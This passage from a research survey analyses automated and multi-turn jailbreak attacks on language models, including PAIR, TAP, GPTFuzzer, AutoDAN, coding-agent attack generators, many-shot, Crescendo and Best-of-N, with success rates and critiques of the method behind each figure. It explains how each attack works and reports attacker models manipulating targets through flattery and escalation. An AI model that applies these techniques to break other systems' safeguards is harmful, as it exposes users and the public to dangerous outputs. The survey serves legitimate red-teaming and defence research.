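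| 2 | Asks for a short scene in which a family lays the breakfast table | Describes a jar of something orange and sticky | 5 | The bot accepted the scene but avoided the word. Choose a task that requires the names of things. |
| 3 | Asks for the shopping list that the family wrote the day before | Lists bread, butter, tea and marmalade | 10 | Nothing, since the attack has succeeded |

The second revision keeps the family's breakfast, which worked, and changes the part that didn't. The graded scores make this easier to follow, but the judge in PAIR's published tests gave only a yes or no. Such a judge would score the first two rounds the same, and the attacker model would have to infer from the replies that the second came closer to succeeding.

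The shopping list is a narrow jailbreak, and PAIR starts again from nothing for each new goal.

### How well PAIR worked

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on the 100 goals in JailbreakBench, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker. The table gives results from the 2024 revision of their paper, along with the average success rate of ten popular templates from Jailbreak Chat. The query counts cover only the goals on which PAIR succeeded.

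| Target model | PAIR | Average queries per success | Hand-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none | 0% |

The comparison with the templates is uneven. PAIR could make up to 90 attempts per goal, while the template column averages the results of separate templates. But the researchers had picked the ten most successful templates.

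PAIR's clearest advantages over GCG were its speed and low cost. An attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds on average and cost less than three cents, whereas GCG took nearly two hours on a specialised processor and made about 256,000 queries per goal. GCG succeeded on 56 per cent of the goals with Vicuna and 2 per cent with Llama 2. Zou and colleagues had reported 84 per cent for Llama 2, but with different requests and test conditions, so success rates from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking attacks. PAIR's readable prompts also got past a perplexity filter more easily than GCG's. The filter reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 88 to 81 per cent and GCG's from 56 to 3 per cent.

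Revising prompts contributed less to PAIR's success than the description of the method suggests. PAIR was most likely to succeed in the first or second round, and beyond 50 rounds its success rate fell because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. In a separate comparison on Vicuna, removing the written assessment lowered success from 93 to 87 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance because the test used only 100 goals. Removing the sample prompts lowered it to 76 per cent. With only the instructions that recommended role play, PAIR would still have found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks for Vicuna. PAIR therefore owed much of its success to the advice people wrote into its instructions and to a large number of different first attempts.

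### Branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) replaced PAIR's separate lines of prompts with a branching search called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP. The attacker model writes several variations of each promising prompt instead of one. A second model, the evaluator, discards variations that are unlikely to work, and TAP sends the rest to the target. The evaluator then scores the replies. If none succeeds, the attacker writes new variations of the highest-scoring prompts.

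*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, a standard way of exploring a tree without following every branch. In its notation, the prompts that survive round t are

$$S_{t+1} = \mathrm{TopK}_W\big(\mathcal{P}^{(t)}_{\text{valid}};\, r\big)$$

Here 𝒫 with the subscript "valid" is the set of variations that are still on topic, r is the evaluator's score from 0 to 10, and W is the number of prompts to keep.

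In the guessing game, the attacker model might produce four variations of the breakfast scene: a shopping list, a café menu, a quarrel over the last slice of toast and a weather report. The evaluator would drop the weather report because it has nothing to do with the goal. The bot would then answer the other three, and TAP would stop if one answer contained the word. Otherwise, with W set to 2, it would continue from the two best variations.

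On a subset of AdvBench, TAP jailbroke GPT-4 on 90 per cent of requests, with an average of 28.8 queries. The best earlier method reached 60 per cent with 37.7 queries. On GPT-4o, TAP raised the success rate from 78 to 94 per cent with 60 per cent fewer queries. Its success rate also remained high on models protected by Llama Guard, a safeguard classifier.

Mehrotra and colleagues then removed each part of the method in turn. With only one variation per round, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84 to 48 per cent. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. Both TAP and PAIR did better when they tried many different ideas than when they kept refining one.

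### Breeding new prompts from old ones

PAIR and TAP start from a goal, while other methods start from jailbreaks that people have already written. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), published a month before PAIR, adapted fuzzing, a software-testing technique dating from 1990 that feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs to find those that crash it. GPTFuzzer alters jailbreak templates, which are prompts with a gap where any forbidden question can go.

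GPTFuzzer picks a template from its pool, has a language model rewrite it, inserts a question and sends the result to the target model. If the judge classifies the response as a successful jailbreak, GPTFuzzer adds the new template to the pool, where it can be rewritten in turn. Otherwise it discards the template.

Choosing the next template involves a trade-off between those that have worked well and those that have had few chances. One of the rules that Yu and colleagues used gives each template the score

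$$\bar r + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n+1}}$$

where r̄ is the template's average success so far, n is the number of times the program has picked it, N is the total number of rounds, and c sets the value of exploration. Suppose N is 100 and c is 0.5. A template with an average of 0.5 after 49 picks scores 0.71, and one with an average of 0.3 after three picks scores 1.06, so the less familiar template goes next. Yu and colleagues found that this rule could still favour the descendants of one early success, and they replaced it with a form of tree search that spreads its choices more widely.

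They report success rates above 90 per cent on ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when every template in the starting pool had failed. The resulting templates also transferred to Claude 2 with a 90 per cent success rate. PAIR never succeeded on Claude 2.1, another sign that these figures depend heavily on the model version, the questions and the judge.

The method also makes it harder to patch a model against known prompts. In one example, an update to ChatGPT had stopped a published template from working. After Yu and colleagues added text to the beginning, the template worked on both versions.

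Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. AutoDAN begins with a hand-written jailbreak and has a language model produce variations of it. It then measures the fitness S of each prompt by how likely the target is to begin its reply agreeably, which is the same quantity that GCG optimises. The fittest prompts pass to the next generation unchanged. AutoDAN picks parents for the remaining places with probability

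$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

so a prompt whose fitness is one point higher is about 2.7 times as likely to become a parent. Some pairs of parents exchange sentences, and the language model rewrites some of the offspring. AutoDAN also gives each word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, then substitutes high-scoring words for near-synonyms elsewhere.

The prompts stay readable because they start as readable text and a language model revises them. However, calculating their fitness requires the target's token probabilities, so an attack on a model that returns only text has to transfer prompts developed on another model.

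### Persuasion, variety and training

PAIR's advice about logic and authority comes from research by Yi Zeng and colleagues, who in 2024 treated jailbreaking as a form of persuasion. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) reports that Zeng's team rephrased forbidden requests with techniques known from human communication, then trained an attacker model on the results. An attacker model can start from a list of such techniques when a plain request fails. In the guessing game, a logical appeal might argue that the game is over and secrecy no longer has a purpose. An appeal to authority might cite a society of quizmasters that recommends revealing answers.

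A list can broaden the search, but an attacker model may still produce mostly one kind of attack, as Perez and colleagues' most successful one did. Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by changing which attacks the search keeps. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri identify its algorithm as MAP-Elites in *AUTORISE* (2026). MAP-Elites keeps an archive arranged as a grid. Each cell holds the best example found so far with a certain combination of features, and a new example competes only with the one in its own cell.

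For the secret-word bot, the rows might be kinds of text, such as poems, lists and letters, and the columns might be tones, such as formal and playful. Even a very effective playful poem could replace only the previous playful poem, so the search would still have to find a formal letter.

Reinforcement learning instead updates the attacker model's weights, so the model can apply what it learned in training to new goals. This requires a good deal of computing and a model whose weights the attacker can change, whereas PAIR works with any capable model without further training.

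Perez and colleagues trained their attacker model this way against a fixed chatbot. In self-play, a more recent approach, attackers and defenders train together, so each faces a stronger opponent as training continues. *RedDarwin* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites GPT-Red as a system that learns to attack through self-play. Developers can also use self-play for defence. The targets tested in *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) included MAGIC-14B, a model whose safety training paired an attacker with a defender.

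### Reasoning models as attackers

In a February 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*, Hagendorff and colleagues asked whether an attacker model still needed any of these techniques. They used reasoning models as attackers. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the target model doesn't see that writing, so the attacker can plan the conversation privately.

The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each received a system prompt with a goal, advice on dealing with refusals and some suggested persuasive strategies. It then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets, and the researchers didn't intervene. Unlike in PAIR, the target could see the earlier turns. The attackers sent 25,200 messages in all, covering 70 goals in seven categories, including cybercrime, weapons and self-harm.

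GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 judged each reply on a scale from 0 to 5. A 5 required detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. The researchers also scored 100 replies themselves, and their average scores agreed closely with the judges'. They couldn't confirm that the dangerous answers were accurate, so the scores are limited evidence of capability gain.

The study's headline figure is an "overall jailbreak success rate" of 97.14 per cent. This means that 68 of the 70 goals received the top score at least once, in any turn of any conversation, from any combination of attacker and target. Each goal had 4 × 9 × 10 = 360 chances. If every reply had an independent 1 per cent chance of the top score, the expected rate would be

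$$1 - 0.99^{360} \approx 0.973$$

or about 97 per cent. Replies within a conversation aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the figure is compatible with a low success rate per reply. By category, the top score went to between 2.31 per cent of replies (drugs) and 7.89 per cent (cybercrime).

For each target, the table gives the share of goals on which at least one of the four attackers obtained the top score.

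| Target model | Goals with a top score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.43% |
| GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply for two goals and DeepSeek-V3 for 63. When the researchers put the goals to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave such replies for only three goals, so the conversations made a large difference. All the targets date from 2025 or earlier.

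The word "autonomous" in the title also needs qualification. The attackers flattered the target or built rapport in about 85 per cent of their messages, and they presented requests as educational or research questions in 69 per cent. Most of these strategies were listed in the system prompt, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little additional creativity. When the researchers replaced the instructions with a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attackers seemed unable to succeed. The setup now needed only a single prompt, but people had tested and refined that prompt extensively.

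In a small test, the researchers defended the target by adding a fixed reminder to every message, telling it to refuse if any earlier message had asked for something harmful. DeepSeek-R1 then obtained the top score with only five of 900 messages. The researchers did not establish whether the reminder would also make a model refuse harmless requests.

### From prompts to strategies

All the methods so far follow a procedure that researchers fixed in advance. PAIR, for example, changes its prompts but repeats the same loop. During 2026, several groups had coding agents rewrite the procedure itself, as *Claudini* did with searches for adversarial strings.

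Gautam and colleagues at Microsoft built AutoRISE, which uses a coding agent to improve a program that generates jailbreaks. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, reads the latest results, forms a hypothesis about what went wrong and edits the program. AutoRISE runs the new version for five minutes and keeps the edit only if the score rises. Attack success makes up 60 per cent of the score. The rest rewards variety, novelty and coverage of different harms and targets, which discourages the agent from repeating one kind of attack.

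They tested how much freedom the agent needed by giving it three sets of permissions for 30 cycles against GPT-4.1. In the later cycles, the average success rate was 46 per cent when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64 per cent when it could also add written strategies, and 79 per cent when it could rewrite the whole program. The success rates in the best single cycles were 55, 83 and 85 per cent respectively. Most of the improvement in peak success therefore came from new strategies, while full access to the program mainly made high success rates more consistent.

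AutoRISE produced two sets of 200 prompts. On models that the agent had not attacked during development, one set succeeded 17.0 percentage points more often than the strongest of eight existing collections. Producing both sets cost $116 and took about 15 hours.

JailbreakSkill divides the attacker's knowledge into separate "skills", each a file that explains when and how to use one technique. Wen and colleagues started with 16, including role play, translation and encoding. A planning model tries them on each goal, and the system records which work for which kinds of harm. It then groups the goals for which every attempt failed, looks for a common reason for the failures, and revises, combines or invents skills to achieve those goals.

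This second stage raised the average success rate by 17.5 points on AdvBench and 13.4 on HarmBench, another set of forbidden requests. With GPT-5.4 as the target, the gain on AdvBench was 48.6 points. But a goal counts as fulfilled if any attempt succeeds, and the second stage gives unsolved goals more attempts, so the rate cannot fall. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts instead of better skills. Several new skills also worked on other prompts and models, which is stronger evidence that the system had learned something.

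For RedDarwin, Ma and colleagues converted 47 published attacks into programs that an agent could run and edit. The agent successfully revised 44 of them, and the average success rate across all 47 rose from 18.8 to 47.3 per cent. One attack's success rate rose from 0.5 to 60.5 per cent. An attack that has stopped working may therefore still contain a useful idea, and a developer that blocks a published attack can't assume it has fixed the underlying weakness.

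Those averages come from the same 50 goals and four models that guided the revisions, so they overstate the method's success. Ma and colleagues also compared the five best original attacks with 11 of the best new ones on 50 fresh goals. On three models that the agent had never attacked, the new attacks succeeded 64.6 per cent of the time and the originals 37.5 per cent. Some of the new attacks had become too specialised. One averaged 96.5 per cent during development but only 12 per cent on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

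In a further test, coding agents could choose freely from the collection and make up to ten queries to the target for each goal. They succeeded on all 50 goals with GPT-5.6 Sol, 92 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5 and 80 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another language model judged the answers, and only its top score counted as a success. These results are among the clearest signs that attacker models still work on closed models released in 2026, although they give little evidence about whether the answers would make anyone more capable.

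Dreadnode, a company that makes red-teaming software, has built an agent that takes a goal in plain English, selects and runs attacks from a library of more than 45, and reports the results. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) say in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours. In their own test on Meta's open model Llama Scout, about 85 per cent of attacks succeeded, and the operator wrote no code.

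### Comparing people with programs

Dreadnode also published the largest comparison of manual and automated attacks in this report. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Dreadnode's puzzle website, Crucible, between February 2024 and March 2025. In several of the puzzles, which resemble the guessing game, the player has to extract a secret string from a bot. Players could type into a chat window or write a program to send their prompts.

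The paper reports success rates of 69.5 per cent for automated approaches and 47.6 per cent for manual ones. Each case is one person working on one puzzle, and it counts as a success if the person eventually solved the puzzle. Only 1.97 per cent of individual attempts succeeded. Automation played a part in 347 of these cases, or about 5 per cent of the total.

The two groups aren't comparable, for several reasons:

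- More than half of the automated cases were hybrids, in which the player also worked by hand. Someone who failed by hand and then succeeded with a program counted as an automated success, and the earlier failure didn't count against the manual group. Purely automated cases had a success rate of 76.9 per cent and hybrids 63.1 per cent.
- The researchers had to infer who was using a program. As a first step, they labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests manual and those of more than 1,000 automated. People who gave up quickly therefore tended to end up in the manual group.
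- Players chose their own approach. Those who could write an attack program may also have been more skilled or more determined.
- Players had more reason to automate hard puzzles than easy ones. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It lowers the automated group's overall success rate, so it may partly offset the others.

The number of attempts per session also differed, but it is unclear by how much. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. But they count 868 automated sessions, which at that average would contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole dataset.

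Attacks classed as "automated" did not necessarily use prompts written by a language model. In one case, a program tried variations on a database query until the 614th succeeded. In another, a person asked a bot to turn its secret into a riddle and got the secret on the 12th attempt. The study supports only the conclusions that people who used programs solved more puzzles and that some puzzles can be solved by repeated attempts. Measuring the effect of automation itself would require randomly assigning similar people to each method and giving them equal numbers of attempts.

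### Do stronger models make stronger attackers?

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation of models is better at breaking the safeguards of other models. A model that plans and argues better would plausibly also write better jailbreaks, but the evidence is mixed.

A control experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues supports their conclusion that reasoning was essential. They gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers, and ran it on a random subset of the goals. Only four of 900 replies received the top score, and the average score was 0.885. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, averaged 1.845 in the main experiment.

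Yet Qwen3 235B, also a reasoning model, averaged only 0.55. It received the top score on 12.86 per cent of the goals, compared with 90 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, 87.14 for Grok 3 Mini and 71.43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Reasoning ability was therefore not enough to make a model an effective attacker. It is hard to say how necessary it was, because the study included only one non-reasoning attacker.

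The earlier PAIR experiments also found that larger models were not consistently better at writing jailbreaks. With Vicuna as the target, Mixtral succeeded on 88 per cent of the goals, the much smaller Vicuna on 78 per cent, and GPT-3.5, the largest of the three by the paper's figures, on 69 per cent. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training hindered it and that the open models were easier to keep to the required format. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar effect in 2026, when it sometimes recognised that a jailbreak had succeeded and refused to continue.

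A model's strength as an attacker thus depends on its general capability, its willingness to attack and its ability to stay in role. None of these comparisons varies capability while holding the other two constant. The 2026 systems add little evidence on this point, because AutoRISE and RedDarwin each used a single coding agent in their main experiments, and JailbreakSkill used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for planning but a model with only 7 billion weights for much of the rewriting. In *Claudini*, the best methods from an open model and from Claude performed about equally well.

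The choice of target model matters at least as much as the attacker's capability. In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, the same four attackers obtained a top score on 63 goals with DeepSeek-V3 and on two with Claude 4 Sonnet. More capable attackers would weaken safeguards overall only if they improved faster than the defences of the models they attack.

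## Long, repeated and multi-turn attacks, and the taxonomies they prompted, 2024 to 2026

Three attacks from 2024 don't fit neatly into the categories of hand-written prompts, strings found by automated search, and prompts written by attacker models. Many-shot jailbreaking fills one very long prompt with examples of compliance with harmful requests. Crescendo approaches its goal through a series of innocuous requests, and Best-of-N sends thousands of slightly garbled copies of the same request. None of them requires access to the target model's weights. Surveys have since sorted jailbreaks in several other ways, and they often put the same attack in different categories.

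### Many-shot jailbreaking

A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. During 2023 the largest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, enough for several novels. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used the extra room for a fake conversation in which a user asks one forbidden question after another and the assistant answers every time. They ended it with the question they wanted answered and sent it all as a single prompt. Each question-and-answer pair is a "shot".

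The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. In the guessing game, the player could submit a transcript of 200 invented games, each with a different secret word, in which the bot gives the word as soon as somebody asks. The last line asks for today's word, and the pattern makes the model likely to answer "marmalade".

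Anil and colleagues got their examples from a model that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety training. The basic attack also requires an API, the interface through which programs send text to a model, because chat websites such as ChatGPT don't let users insert fake earlier turns.

Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently on tasks ranging from insults to violent content. About 128 were enough to change how Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B answered yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, which is easier than getting a model to give detailed instructions for a crime. On requests for harmful help, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful responses was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

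The examples did not have to match the topic of the final question. When that question concerned deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture of every topic except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. An attacker who lacks some piece of forbidden knowledge can't write examples that contain it, but a long and varied enough set of other examples might serve as a universal jailbreak.

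### A power law in the number of examples

The attack strengthened in a regular way as Anil and colleagues added examples:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful response} \mid n \text{ shots})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side measures how unlikely a given harmful response is, averaged over many requests, and would be zero if the response were certain. n is the number of examples, C sets how unlikely the response is at the start, α sets how quickly further examples make it more likely, and K is a floor that remains however many examples the attacker adds. If K is zero, the equation gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, where C sets the intercept and α sets the slope.

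Suppose K is zero and the attacker needs the left side to fall to a level L. The number of examples required is

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

A defence that doubles C forces the attacker to use four times as many examples if α is 0.5, and 16 times as many if α is 0.25. That may be enough protection when the context window is short, but in a long window the attacker can still add enough examples to succeed. To make longer prompts useless to the attacker, a defence would have to bring α close to zero or raise K.

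Safety training, whether supervised or by reinforcement learning, raised C but left α largely unchanged, even when Anil and colleagues trained the model to respond harmlessly to many-shot prompts. Those training prompts contained at most ten examples, and the attack became effective again on longer ones. The researchers acknowledge that a different kind of training might do better.

They also found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as answering trivia questions, which suggests that the attack works by the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, a developer can't easily remove one without damaging the other. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a higher α, so the attack needed fewer examples to work on them. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on a newer open model, Llama 3.1 8B.

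Changing the prompt before it reached the model looked more promising. On a test about deception, a prompt with 205 examples succeeded 61 per cent of the time. Putting examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the rate only to 54 per cent, but putting written warnings before and after it lowered the rate to 2 per cent. Anil and colleagues had not yet measured how the warnings would affect ordinary use.

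### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes Crescendo, an attack whose messages contain almost no forbidden material. This gives a filter less to look for than a many-shot prompt, which is full of such material. Crescendo begins with a general question related to the goal, and each later message asks the model to develop something from its own last reply. The Microsoft researchers compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" tactic, in which a person who has agreed to a small favour is more likely to agree to a larger one.

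The player might ask the secret-word bot what people in Britain eat for breakfast. The bot mentions toast with an orange spread. The player asks how families used to make the spread, then for the label on one of their jars. The player has never mentioned the game or its answer, so a filter that checks one message at a time has little to flag.

The researchers first ran the attack by hand on seven chat systems and models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama. If a model refused, they edited the question and sent it again, or started a new conversation. With at most four attempts per task, they completed all ten test tasks on every system except Gemini Ultra, where they completed nine. On Gemini Pro, a separate output filter caught two of the successful responses.

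The researchers examined the mechanism on Llama 2 70B with a mild goal, a paragraph containing a particular swear word. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure", which usually led to compliance, rather than "I", which usually led to a refusal. The second message asked for a history of the word. The model had a 36.2 per cent chance of complying if this message opened the conversation, and a 99.99 per cent chance if the researchers had already asked for a short history of English swearing. The model then had a 99.9 per cent chance of complying with the final request, which asked for a paragraph using "it". When the researchers named the word instead of writing "it", the chance fell below 1 per cent. This is a single conversation with one model, but it supports their view that the model's own replies were the main reason the attack worked.

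Russinovich and colleagues also automated the attack with GPT-4 as the attacker model. Unlike PAIR, which starts a new conversation for each prompt, their program continues one conversation for up to ten rounds. When the target refuses, the program deletes the question and the refusal from the target's history and tries another wording. The table gives success rates on 50 AdvBench requests, with ten runs per request.

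| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, at least one run | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |

The paper's summary gives Crescendo's advantage on GPT-4 as 29 to 61 per cent. The lower figure is the 16.2-point gap with PAIR divided by Crescendo's own rate. The usual method, dividing by PAIR's rate, would put Crescendo about 40 per cent ahead. The comparison with many-shot jailbreaking is also rough, because that attack had no public code and the researchers rebuilt it with 100 examples from GPTFuzzer's data.

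When Crescendo was published, benchmarks consisted of single prompts, so they couldn't test for attacks spread over a conversation. A fixed list of conversations wouldn't work either, because each message depends on the target's last reply. Russinovich and colleagues proposed using their program, which automates the attack, as the test instead. Hagendorff and colleagues later used reasoning models to attack newer targets through conversations of this kind, and the results varied widely.

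### Best-of-N

The third attack requires almost no skill. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took a forbidden request, scrambled some letters, randomly changed the case of others, and altered a few characters. They sent the result to the target and repeated the process with new random changes until a judge found a harmful response or they reached N attempts. In the guessing game, one attempt might read "wHat is teh SECrte wrod?"

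"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested 159 requests from HarmBench, with up to 10,000 variations of each. People checked every response that the automatic judge had flagged, and a response counted as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. Sent once and unchanged, the requests succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate rose to 41 per cent with 100 variations and 78 per cent with 10,000. With 10,000 variations, it was 89 per cent on GPT-4o and 50 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro. All these models date from 2024. The method also worked with pictures of the request in varied fonts and colours, and with recordings that had altered speed, pitch and background noise.

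Repetition explains only part of the attack's success. With 500 attempts on text, random changes to the prompt produced a success rate 3.5 to 22 times that of resending the same words. Randomness in the model's choice of tokens mattered less than one might expect. At temperature zero, where the software nearly always picks the likeliest token, the success rate on text fell by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

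Hughes and colleagues found no pattern in the changes that worked. When they sent successful prompts again, the prompts worked only 15 per cent of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A Best-of-N success therefore depends mostly on chance, whereas a user could copy DAN from Reddit and expect it to work.

Best-of-N combines well with other attacks. Used alone on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a prefix of 100 many-shot examples succeeded on only 6.3 per cent of the requests. Adding the prefix to Best-of-N cut the number of attempts needed for a 74 per cent success rate from about 6,000 to 274. Even 274 garbled versions of one forbidden question would be easy to notice for a company that monitors its customers' accounts.

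### Why further attempts keep succeeding

Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate (ASR) with another power law:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = a\,N^{-b}$$

Here a sets the success rate for a single attempt, and b sets how fast the rate rises with more attempts. With a = 3 and b = 0.3, the starting values for their fits, the rate is 5 per cent after one attempt, 47 per cent after 100 and 83 per cent after 10,000. The fitted b was similar for many models, while a varied a good deal. From the first 1,000 attempts on text, they predicted the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points, although they tended to underestimate the highest rates.

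The formula resembles the one for many-shot jailbreaking but describes something else. Anil and colleagues measured how likely one response becomes as a single prompt grows, whereas Hughes and colleagues counted how many goals have yielded at least once after N separate prompts. The second curve depends on how much the goals differ in difficulty. If goal i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, the share of m goals still unfulfilled after N attempts is, on average,

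$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)^N$$

If every goal had a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt, 50 attempts at each would fulfil 99.5 per cent of them. If half the goals had only a 0.1 per cent chance, 50 attempts would fulfil 52 per cent, and it would take about 3,900 to reach 99 per cent. When goals vary widely in difficulty, the easy ones are fulfilled quickly and the harder ones progressively later, which can produce a power law. If the number of goals with a chance near p is proportional to p raised to the power b − 1 when p is small, the share still unfulfilled after N attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to N raised to the power −b. When b is small, many of the goals are very hard.

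The Best-of-N power law is only approximate. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) refitted the data and found that Llama 3 8B did not follow it. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which drew 10,000 variations of each prompt, found that the slope drifts as N grows. At the largest N, only the hardest prompt in the test set remains, and its failures decline exponentially. The switch to exponential decline came at a larger N when the set contained more prompts, so it is a product of small test sets. Predictions over a tenfold increase in N seem reasonable, but Hughes and colleagues' suggestion that Best-of-N may eventually jailbreak any request goes well beyond the data.

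The number of attempts can also mislead. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that N attempts count as separate attempts only if they differ, either because the prompts vary or because the target or its defence behaves randomly. Sending one prompt ten thousand times to a model that always gives the same answer amounts to one attempt. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses divided by N, which was between 0.97 and 1 in its main tests.

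Defenders would prefer to change b, for the same reason they would prefer to change α. In the LessWrong discussion *Best of N Jailbreaking*, one participant noted that circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the activations that lead to harmful output, slightly altered the slope compared with ordinary Llama 3. The attack success rate still reached 52 per cent after 10,000 attempts.

### Five ways of sorting jailbreaks

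Classifying jailbreaks by whether people, searches or attacker models find the prompts suits a history, because these methods need different resources and began at different times. The attacks of 2024 blur these categories. People devised the layout of the many-shot prompt, and a model wrote the examples. Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand, then automated it with GPT-4. Best-of-N is a search, but neither a gradient nor a model guides it.

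*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey whose latest revision covers 272 studies up to May 2026, divides attacks by access into black-box and white-box, then sorts them by method. It gives each attack every label that applies, because a single label would hide combinations. Crescendo is classified under gradual escalation.

A third approach sorts attacks by rhetorical technique. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, ran a red-teaming challenge and derived seven families of attack: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. They used these to label 1,364 Italian conversations in which hostile intent often emerged gradually.

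*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, by Carlos Peláez-González and colleagues, sorts attacks by the gap in training that they exploit. It adds lack of robustness to the two causes Wei and colleagues identified, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives arise where helpful and harmful responses overlap in the safety-training data. A model lacks robustness where safety training included too few examples of a kind of harmful request, so that slightly reworded requests get through. This is hard to separate from mismatched generalisation, where training included no such examples, because the two differ only in degree.

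Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, sort 43 methods by which of four failures they exploit and whether it arises in training or during text generation. Two failures come from training. Out-of-distribution attacks use inputs that were rare in the training data, and implicit-pattern attacks use habits the model learned from human writing, such as deferring to authority. The other two arise while the model generates text. Attention dilution means long or distracting text leaves less of the model's attention for the harmful part. Prefix dependency means the model builds on what it has already written without reassessing it.

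The table places four attacks in each scheme. The rhetorical labels are based on the names Giarrusso and colleagues gave their families of attacks. The persona entry in the last row is Zhou and colleagues' label for a method that writes persona prompts automatically.

| Scheme | Persona prompt | Searched string (GCG) | PAIR prompt | Many-shot context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what finds it | A person | A gradient search | An attacker model | A person designs it and a model writes the examples |
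| Access and method (Hong and colleagues) | Black-box, role play | White-box, optimised suffix | Black-box, written by a model | Black-box, in-context learning |
| Rhetorical technique (Giarrusso and colleagues) | Impersonation | No good fit, perhaps obfuscation | Usually persuasion or impersonation | No good fit, perhaps cognitive overload |
| Gap left by training (Peláez-González and colleagues) | Competing objectives | Lack of robustness | Competing objectives | Competing objectives |
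| Failure exploited (Zhou and colleagues) | Implicit pattern, attention dilution | Implicit pattern, prefix dependency | Implicit pattern, attention dilution | Out-of-distribution, implicit pattern, attention dilution |

### Where the schemes agree and conflict

The searched string differs from the other three attacks in every row, although it shares one label with them in the last. The persona prompt and the PAIR prompt have the same labels in the last two rows, which makes sense because PAIR's instructions recommend role play among other approaches, and the target model receives the same kind of text whoever wrote it.

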